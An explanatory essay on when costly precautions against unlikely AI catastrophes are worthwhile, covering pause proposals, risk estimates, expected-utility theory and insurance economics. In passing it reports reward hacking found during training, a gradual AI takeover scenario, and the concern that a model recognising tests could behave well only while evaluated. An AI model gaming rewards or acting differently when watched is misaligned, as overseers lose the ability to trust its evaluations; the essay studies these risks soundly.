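# When Costly Precautions Against Unlikely AI Catastrophes Are Worth Taking: Risk Aversion, Utility and the Insurance Comparison

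## What AI precautions cost and what they might prevent

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can take precautions against disaster, such as holding back a release, pausing development or spending more on safety work. Each precaution is certain to cost them money, though the disaster might never have happened without it. Economists and philosophers analyze such choices with expected-utility theory, which weights the worth of each possible outcome by its probability. The theory also explains why a homeowner buys fire insurance that costs more than its average payout. Whether similar reasoning supports a pause in AI development depends on what the pause costs, how far it lowers the risk, and how to value a loss as large as human extinction.

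The catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss, such as AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. A takeover would probably happen in steps, so there is no clear point at which it becomes a catastrophe. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, lists markers that range from an early one, when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data center, to a late one, when more than a billion people have died. By then, governments may have long since lost the power to intervene.

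Smaller disasters, from which the world could recover, matter too, and their damage is easier to estimate in dollars. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

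### The precautions and their price

The mildest precaution is to delay selling a finished model. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws, in February 2026, but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, a limited set of partners used them for cyberdefense. In a reply to a critic that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He gave no dollar figure. He also described an ongoing commercial cost, because filters strict enough to stop would-be makers of biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their looser filters to those customers.

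Delaying a model's release protects against misuse by outsiders but does much less about the risks from a model that its developer keeps using. When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026).

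Precautions during AI development have so far been small. The Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic threw away three days of training in February after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds loopholes that earn reward without doing the task. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments.

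The AI Futures Project published four options for larger steps a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development. The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, the most capable ones, including those that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep selling current products but forgo the next model and whatever it would have earned. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

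Another option would replace the ban with a requirement that companies give at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would have companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its products would then pay for all the research and have to give its rivals the findings. But companies will not want to run experiments on their best code if they must reveal it, so the group suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

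Instead of setting minimum shares, a rule could let companies spend their computing power as they like but use an AI model in their own research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. How much this would slow their research depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is disputed. If the speedup is small, relying on older models is a small handicap. If it is enormous, the rule would slow research a great deal, in just the situation where its supporters most want that. Skeptics of runaway self-improvement should therefore expect the rule to be only a small burden.

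The option the AI Futures Project considers ideal, though hardest to run, is a direct cap on risk, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and a company could stay under the cap by slowing down or by choosing safer methods, even ones that need ten times the computing power. To illustrate how such a cap might be set, the group supposes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover. It supposes that the cap could lower that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

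As an illustration, if three companies each run a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold enormously high, noting that the US Federal Aviation Administration tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

All four options also reduce the American lead. The group puts that lead at roughly four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States can therefore gain about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. Besides the commercial loss, if a less careful developer overtakes a careful one, the precaution has raised part of the risk it was supposed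 to lower. Amodei relies partly on this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down instead.

Delayed benefits are the hardest downside of AI precautions to estimate. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay means that people die who would have lived. But existing AI would keep running during a pause. The AI Futures Project's longer plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as delaying superintelligence until 2040, includes a pause of a couple of years. A Semafor columnist argued that current systems could drive years of growth during that pause, given enough data centers. Society would therefore lose only the extra benefit that newer models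 would have added in that time, which neither Amodei nor the columnist quantifies.

Whether extra time lowers the risk depends on when it comes and how developers use it. Amodei thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend).

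### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from well under 1 percent to near certainty. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in AI risk at the same tournament gave 3 percent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The average was about three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are at the high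 end of the range.

That an AI catastrophe is unlikely is therefore an assumption, and some people close to the technology reject it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026) mentions a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The quoted warning includes no probability, but its wording suggests that the researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

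The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Extinction by 2100, for example, is a narrower event than things going badly. Forecasters also make different assumptions about how developers and governments will behave, often without stating them. Amodei objects to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, a single probability is of limited use to someone deciding on a precaution, who needs to know the chance of catastrophe both with and without it.

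Little evidence supports any of these numbers. Insurers can count past house fires, but no one has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to count. Survey answers are personal judgments, and a good record of forecasting next year's elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events in 2100. AI companies instead write arguments that the risk from particular models is small.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is a detailed example. A main claim is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. On each line alone, Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they fail more or less independently. A model that recognized tests and behaved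 well during them could undermine several at once, and the report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The overall risk rating is also given in words, and Anthropic moved it from "very low" in February to "low" in August, as ITmedia (2026) reported.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples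 that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

A risk rating that rests on weak capabilities can quickly become outdated. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent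 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying it could help other developers. METR thought much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways anyway.

### The plain cost-benefit test

The simplest way to turn a probability into a decision is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion. Write *p*₀ for the chance of the loss without the precaution, *p*₁ for the chance with it, *L* for the size of the loss and *C* for the cost of the precaution. The test is then to take the precaution if

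(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Suppose delaying a model's release would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion (0.005 × $1 trillion). By expected value alone, the delay is worthwhile if it costs $3 billion in lost sales and postponed benefits, but not if it costs $8 billion.

Only the size of the reduction in probability matters in this formula, so going from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth as much as going from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. The starting probability still limits what a precaution can be worth, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. With $1 trillion at stake, eliminating a risk of 1 in 100 is worth $10 billion, and eliminating a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth $10 million. A reader could fairly call either risk "low", so a verbal rating cannot settle how much a company should spend.

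The cut in probability must also be a net figure. If a pause makes one developer's models safer but lets a careless rival take the lead, *p*₁ must include the danger from the rival. The AI Futures Project's drop from 75 to around 40 percent is meant as a net figure, since it assumes that the United States stays ahead. The formula works well enough unchanged for the smaller disaster that Amodei describes. A $3 billion precaution against a botnet that would do $300 billion of damage, an illustrative figure within his range, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point.

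The test leaves out the chooser's attitude to risk. It treats a certain loss of $5 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad, but many people would pay extra to eliminate the risk of the larger loss. It also assumes that money can measure what is at stake. A government can estimate the cost of rebuilding computer networks after an attack, but human extinction cannot be repaired and would leave nobody to compensate, so the formula gives no answer until someone decides what to use for *L*.

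## Risk aversion, and why utility is not money

Three centuries ago, mathematicians learned from a gambling puzzle that expected monetary value can be a poor guide to what a risk is worth to the person facing it. The lasting solution was to average how much the outcomes are worth to that person, which economists call utility, instead of averaging the amounts of money.

### The St Petersburg game

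Nicolas Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, described the puzzle in a letter in 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on throw *n* is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value. Since the number of throws has no limit, the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable person would gladly sell the right to play for 20 ducats.

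His cousin Daniel published what became the standard solution in 1738. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (translated 1954), Bernoulli imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because the ticket's utility depends on how much each man already has. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to existing wealth, so one ducat adds as much utility for someone with 100 ducats as ten ducats add for someone with 1,000. Utility then rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

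With logarithmic utility, the game is worth only two ducats to someone who owns nothing else, about three to someone with ten ducats and about six to someone with a thousand. Those are its values to a person who already holds the right to play. The most a person would pay for that right is lower, because the price makes the buyer poorer. *Risk and choice*, a history of the field by Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), puts it at 2.88 ducats for someone with ten.

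Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached a similar solution in 1728. He first supposed that money beyond about 17 million ducats would bring no further pleasure, which reduced the game's value to 13 ducats. He then tried measuring a prize's worth by its square root, which reduced the value to just under three ducats.

Cramer's ceiling is an early case of bounded utility, which keeps expected utility finite however fast the prizes grow. Logarithms and square roots have no upper limit. According to the reference article *St. Petersburg paradox*, Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the puzzle returns for any unbounded utility function if the prizes grow fast enough. If a player has logarithmic utility, for example, Peter could offer e raised to the power 2ⁿ ducats on throw *n*. The utility of that prize is about 2ⁿ and its probability is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility is infinite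 again.

### What the axioms require

Bernoulli gave no proof that a sensible person has to average utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944. They showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the conditions in modern form as four axioms.

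Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. This is hard to meet when the options differ in kind, such as teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who violates it might trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A, leaving them with the option they started with and less money.

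Continuity requires that if A is the worst of three options, B the middle one and C the best, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. So however bad an outcome is, a person should accept some small enough chance of it in return for a modest gain. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of being killed by a car. Someone who would not accept any chance of human extinction, however small, for any benefit violates continuity.

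Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose a company prefers a slow release of a model to a fast one, and then learns that a regulator may ban the model. If the chance of a ban is the same either way, the company should still plan for a slow release. Many people violate this axiom in some choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Theories that allow aversion to risk in utility itself do not assume the axiom.

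The proof also yields a way to measure utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The scale could also run from 1 to 5, which would put Bangkok at 4 without changing her choices. The zero of utility is a convention, like the zero on a thermometer. The scale describes only her preferences, so comparing her 0.75 with anyone else's requires further assumptions.

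Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to people who must judge the probabilities themselves, as anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe must.

### Measuring risk aversion

In expected-utility theory, a person is risk averse about money if their utility curve is concave, meaning it flattens as the amount grows. Bernoulli described a gambler with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on an even bet and ends up with either 50 or 150. The expected amount is 100, but with logarithmic utility the bet is only as good as a sure 87 ducats (the square root of 50 × 150). That sure amount is the bet's certainty equivalent, and the shortfall of 13 ducats is the risk premium. For a gambler who starts with 200 ducats, the premium on the same bet is only about six.

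John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow independently developed the usual measure of how risk averse someone is, in the 1960s. It divides the rate at which the curve bends by its slope: −*u*″(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), where *w* is wealth. For a small risk, the premium is about half this number times the variance of the outcome. Multiplying the measure by *w* gives relative risk aversion, which describes attitudes to gambles over a given share of wealth. Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth or consumption, and write it as γ. Utility then has the form

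*u*(*c*) = *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ), or ln *c* when γ = 1

where *c* is consumption, or wealth in a simple example. Each doubling of *c* divides the value of an extra dollar by 2 if γ is 1, by 4 if γ is 2 and by 8 if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

As an illustration, take a firm worth $100 billion with a 1 percent chance of losing $90 billion, and treat it as a single owner with no other wealth. The expected loss is $0.9 billion. With γ = 2, the utility of *w* billion dollars is −1/*w*, so the firm's expected utility is 0.99 × (−1/100) + 0.01 × (−1/10), or −0.0109. A sure $91.7 billion has the same utility. The firm would therefore pay up to $8.3 billion to remove the risk. The same calculation for other values of γ gives:

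| γ | Certainty equivalent | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no risk aversion) | $99.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1 | $97.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2 | $91.7 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 3 | $70.9 billion | $29.1 billion |

The amounts rise so steeply because the loss would leave the firm with a tenth of its wealth. An extra dollar would then be worth 10 times as much to the firm as before the loss at γ = 1, and 1,000 times as much at γ = 3. Pratt and Arrow's approximation for small risks misses most of this increase, and puts the payment at γ = 3 at about $2.1 billion. For a small loss, the value of γ hardly matters. If the firm had a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million, and even at γ = 3 it would pay only about $10.15 million to avoid the risk.

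Much therefore depends on γ, and estimates of it vary widely. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, gathered 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from data on consumption and investment returns. A risk-averse household will hold an asset that does badly in hard times only if it pays more on average, so the size of that extra return can be used to estimate γ. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of striking or statistically significant results to get published, the economists found an average γ of 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research.

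*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), a working paper on the same data, estimated that publication bias had inflated the average estimate of risk aversion about sevenfold in both fields. It also collected the values that other economists assume in their models, and the most common was 10.

Their average of 1 for economics doesn't straightforwardly support logarithmic utility, because γ in the formula above also governs how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and the evidence on that behavior points to a γ of about 3. All of these estimates also come from ordinary changes in consumption and asset prices, so they are weak evidence about how much people would value consumption at ten or a hundred times today's level, which some forecasts of AI-driven growth predict.

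### Counting risk aversion twice

In expected utility theory, the utility numbers come from a person's choices between gambles, so they already include that person's attitude to risk. People who know they are risk averse often want to add a safety margin after calculating expected utility, but this would count their risk aversion twice.

For the firm with γ = 2, the 1 percent risk lowers expected utility by 0.0009, as much as paying $8.3 billion would. If an executive raised the 0.0009 by half to be safe, because the firm is risk averse, the firm would approve a precaution costing up to $11.9 billion. But γ = 2 already accounts for the firm's risk aversion, and a firm with that γ would rather live with the risk than pay more than $8.3 billion. If the firm really would pay $11.9 billion, its γ is a little under 2.3, and the executive should correct γ instead of adjusting the result.

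There can be good reasons for a margin other than risk aversion. For example, someone who shares METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk assessment can raise the estimated probability of catastrophe and then calculate expected utility as before.

The warning also applies only to utilities of this kind. Death counts and 0-to-10 happiness ratings don't measure anyone's attitude to risk, so a planner who averages deaths might reasonably want to give extra weight to the chance of a very large number of them. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that even within expected-utility theory, risk aversion comes from both the falling value of extra money and a separate attitude to pure risk. Two people could get the same benefit from each extra dollar and still choose different gambles. Their utility curves would differ, and each curve would already reflect both sources of risk aversion.

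### Where extinction goes on the scale

Extinction can't be treated as the loss of all the world's wealth, because property has value only if there are people to use it. The problem shows up on Bernoulli's own scale, where utility is the logarithm of wealth. He counted food and the ability to earn a living as wealth, so everyone has some "unless he starves to death". Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, starving to death is infinitely bad on his scale, and any chance of it, however small, outweighs any finite gain.

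The illustrative firm has the same problem. As its possible loss grows from $90 billion toward the full $100 billion, the amount it would pay to avoid the risk also approaches $100 billion for any γ of 1 or more, even if the chance of the loss is one in a trillion. Such a firm violates continuity. People clearly don't value their own lives this way, since they cross streets. The infinite loss of utility comes from extending the formula down to zero wealth, where no data support it.

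Economists avoid this by giving death a place of its own. They set its utility at zero and write the utility of a year of life as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1

The constant *ū* has no effect on choices between gambles over money, since it raises the utility of every outcome equally. It matters only when death is a possible outcome, because it determines how much better living is than dying. Economists can estimate it from choices in which people accept a small risk of death in return for money. Gollier and colleagues credit Jacques Drèze with the standard model of such choices. Drèze published it in French in 1962, and Thomas Schelling and Michael Jones-Lee later developed it independently.

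As an invented example, suppose workers will take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death if it pays $1,000 more. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives a value of a statistical life of $10 million. If the workers have about 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, ignoring any discount for later years. If they consume $50,000 a year, a year of life is worth five times what they consume in it.

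If we measure consumption in units of $50,000, then *c* = 1 today. Marginal utility at that level is 1 whatever γ is, so the utility of a year of life is 5. With γ = 2, utility is *ū* − 1/*c*, which makes *ū* equal to 6. Doubling consumption raises the utility of a year from 5 to 5.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it to 6. With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, but consumption would have to grow about 150-fold to double the utility of a year. Economists who disagree about γ can therefore disagree greatly about how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify.

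Setting death at zero counts what each person would lose by dying. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and we can't infer how much that matters from the wages of people in dangerous jobs. Someone could try to place extinction on the scale directly, as the traveler placed Bangkok. If they find today's world exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a flourishing future and a 10 percent chance of extinction, they have put today's world nine-tenths of the way up the scale from extinction to a flourishing future. But few people have ever made a choice like that, so answers to such questions would be much less reliable than evidence from wages.

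### Doubling or destroying the world

Some people deny that value levels off or reaches a ceiling when the outcomes are whole populations. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large charitable donor, took this view in a January 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He agreed strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then offered him a bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

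Bankman-Fried was willing to play, mainly on the condition that the two Earths could not interact. If they were in the same universe, humanity might have settled the second planet anyway, so the bet would not really double anything. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

If value is proportional to the number of Earths, each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.12 percent. After a hundred rounds, the expected value is more than seven Earths and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰. Playing another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, yet someone who never stops is certain to lose everything. If there is no limit on the number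 of rounds, no stopping point maximizes expected value.

A chooser whose value curve bends only slightly should refuse the bet as Cowen put it. If destruction has a value of zero, the chooser should decline the first round when a second Earth would add less than about 96 percent (49/51) of the value of the first. But Menger's point applies here too. If value rises with the square root of the number of Earths, Cowen can offer to quadruple the number instead of doubling it, and the expected value again goes up by 2 percent each round. The chooser is protected from every version of the bet only if value has a ceiling.

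A ceiling is hard to defend if the second Earth is full of people whose lives are as good as ours, because beyond some point extra lives would count for almost nothing. Someone who values all lives equally but still finds the bet reckless needs a different reason to refuse it, such as aversion to risk in utility itself.

The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud in March 2024 described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024) reprinted the remark in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The fraud is not evidence for or against the reasoning behind the bet.

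### Money, years and lives

Cowen's bet concerns the number of people, whereas γ describes how the value of consumption falls as one person consumes more. A simple way to value a whole population keeps them apart:

total utility = *N* × *T* × *u*(*c*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *T* is how many years each lives, and *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year. With the invented figures above and γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises the total by 10 percent, while doubling the number of people or the length of their lives raises it by 100 percent. A planner who used this formula would refuse a gamble with a 51 percent chance of unlimited wealth and a 49 percent chance of extinction, but would accept the same odds for doubling everyone's lifespan.

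The formula doesn't prove that lives and years should count in proportion to their number. Somebody might prefer 40 more years for certain to equal chances of 80 more years and immediate death, because later years seem less valuable. The same person might be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 200 or none. Evidence about γ can't show how much to value extra years or extra lives. Nor can it show how much to value the cures that Amodei hopes AI will bring, insofar as they give people more years of life and not just more to consume.

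Confusing these quantities can make a donor too willing to gamble. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host suggested to Bankman-Fried that philanthropists are risk neutral because they don't face the diminishing returns of spending on themselves, and that they might therefore become the richest people in the world. Bankman-Fried thought there was probably something to this. But even if every life saved counts equally, the argument works only if each extra million dollars saves as many lives as the last. He had told Cowen that billions of dollars a year could be spent very effectively, but also that the effective altruism movement needed new ways to spend money before it could use all it was going to have. If the best opportunities run out first, a donor who values every life equally should still be somewhat risk averse about money.

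## How insurance works and where the comparison with AI precautions fails

A homeowner who buys fire insurance will probably pay premiums for decades without making a claim. Policyholders as a group usually pay in more than they get back, because premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit. Buying insurance can still be rational for someone averse to risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might rationally accept the certain cost of a pause to guard against a disaster that will probably never happen.

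Precautions against AI catastrophes resemble insurance in two ways. If the disaster never comes, that doesn't prove the developer wasted its money, and a precaution can be worth more than the average loss it prevents. But insurance helps by paying people after a loss, which a pause in AI development doesn't do.

### Why people pay more than the average loss

Insurance moves money from times when the buyer is well off to times when a disaster has made them poor, and an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person. Suppose a homeowner has $500,000, including a $400,000 house that has a 1 percent chance of burning down each year. Her expected loss is $4,000 a year. If her utility is logarithmic, a dollar is worth five times as much to her after an uninsured fire as before it, and she would pay up to about $8,000 a year for a policy that covers the whole loss.

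Princeton University's lecture notes *Demand for Insurance* (2009) show that how much cover she should buy depends on the price. At a fair price, the premium equals the average payout, so each dollar of cover costs her one cent. She should keep adding cover as long as a dollar would be worth more to her after a fire than without one. This is true until she has enough cover that a fire would leave her no poorer, so she insures the full $400,000. In practice, insurers add a loading to the fair price for their costs and profit, so she should stop earlier, at a point where a fire would still leave her somewhat poorer.

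Economists call this Mossin's theorem, after Jan Mossin, who published it in 1968 in *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing* (reprinted 1992). Schlesinger (2006), in *Mossin's Theorem for Upper-Limit Insurance Policies*, proved that it also holds for policies that pay only up to a fixed limit. For the illustrative homeowner, the best amounts of cover are:

| Price of $100 of cover | Cover she buys if γ = 1 | Cover she buys if γ = 2 |
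|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (fair) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $1.50 | $233,000 | $308,000 |
| $2.00 | $149,000 | $253,000 |
| $5.00 | none | $122,000 |

Real insurance purchases are not always good evidence of what is rational. Kenneth Arrow proved that when a policy's price depends only on its average payout, the best policy for a risk-averse buyer pays nothing for losses below a deductible and covers everything above it. Small losses hardly change what a dollar is worth to the buyer, so someone who insures them mostly pays for the loading. Flåm (2002), in *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?*, uses a formula by Jacques Drèze to calculate how risk averse someone must be to choose a low deductible. For the homeowner at a 50 percent loading, the formula implies that a $1,000 deductible makes sense only if γ is at least about 165, while published averages run from about 1 to 7. People who buy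 such policies may be making a mistake, so the comparison is best limited to losses large enough to change what a dollar is worth.

Companies have less reason than households to be risk averse, because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk neutral and argues that large firms buy insurance for the loss-prevention and claims services that come with it. But shareholders can't spread the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all their investments at once.

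### Insurance, smaller losses and lower chances

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker compare insurance with two other ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance leaves the loss as it is and compensates the person who suffers it. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do in a fire. Self-protection, or prevention, makes the loss less likely, as strong locks do with burglary. Some purchases do both. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the example of good brakes, which make a car crash less likely and less severe.

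A pause in AI development is mainly prevention. Offline backups and plans for restoring power after a cyberattack are self-insurance, since they limit the damage from a successful attack. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos models was prevention, because it gave defenders time to repair their software. Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

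Insurance and backups help most when the disaster happens. A pause meant to prevent the disaster costs the same whether or not the disaster happens, and if it happens anyway, the developer bears the full loss with less money left. Risk aversion is therefore a more reliable reason to buy insurance than to pay for prevention.

Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and limiting losses oneself (self-insurance) are substitutes, so people spend more on limiting losses when insurance gets more expensive. Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to prevent a loss, depending partly on whether the insurer lowers the premium for customers who take precautions.

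Prevention can be worth more when insurance is unavailable. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977), Philip Cook and Daniel Graham repeat an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Every year a fire does $10,000 of damage in a town that has no insurance, and the town is willing to pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that would prevent it. If the townspeople could insure one another, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year to them. So the lack of insurance against an AI catastrophe is no argument against trying to prevent one.

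### After extinction, nobody can collect

The homeowner buys cover because a dollar is worth more to her after a fire. After human extinction a dollar would be worth nothing, since nobody would be left to spend it, so by the same reasoning she should buy no cover against extinction. Cook and Graham describe a milder case. A household has good reason to insure the life of a parent who earns its income, but no financial reason to insure the life of a dependent child, who adds to its expenses. The parents would give almost anything to keep the child alive, but money would do little for them if the child died.

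The comparison can fail even while people are still alive. An insurance contract is worth something only if a court can establish what happened and make the insurer pay. This can be difficult even after ordinary disasters. After the 2005 hurricanes in the United States, homeowners and insurers argued over whether wind or water had done the damage. In a gradual AI takeover, people might not agree on when the loss occurred, and courts might eventually lose the power to enforce the contract.

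Insurance can work as usual for disasters that leave people, insurers and courts in place. A company whose computers a botnet has wrecked needs money badly, and a payout could save it. The remaining difficulty is proving that the policy applies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, note that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed or just part of the background. For example, victims of a fake video of their chief executive might claim under a crime policy, while a lawyer who cites a case invented by AI might claim under a professional negligence policy.

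### A loss that strikes everyone at once

An insurer can charge little more than the average loss because its customers' houses rarely burn down in the same year. Together, 10,000 households like the homeowner's would lose an average of $40 million a year. If the fires are independent, the total typically strays from that average by only about $4 million (its standard deviation). With more households, the total payout varies more in dollars but less as a share of the premiums.

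Now suppose that either all the houses burn or none do, again with a 1 percent chance of fire each year. The average loss is still $40 million a year, but when the fire comes the pool owes $4 billion, which is a hundred years of fair premiums. Even a slight correlation between losses makes the pool's losses harder to predict. With a correlation of 0.04 between any two houses, the standard deviation rises to about $80 million, and adding more households hardly reduces it as a share of premiums. Louaas and Picard's *Optimal insurance coverage of low-probability catastrophic risks* identifies preferences for which buyers still place significant value on coverage against very unlikely large losses. It also finds that correlation between losses affects what insurers charge.

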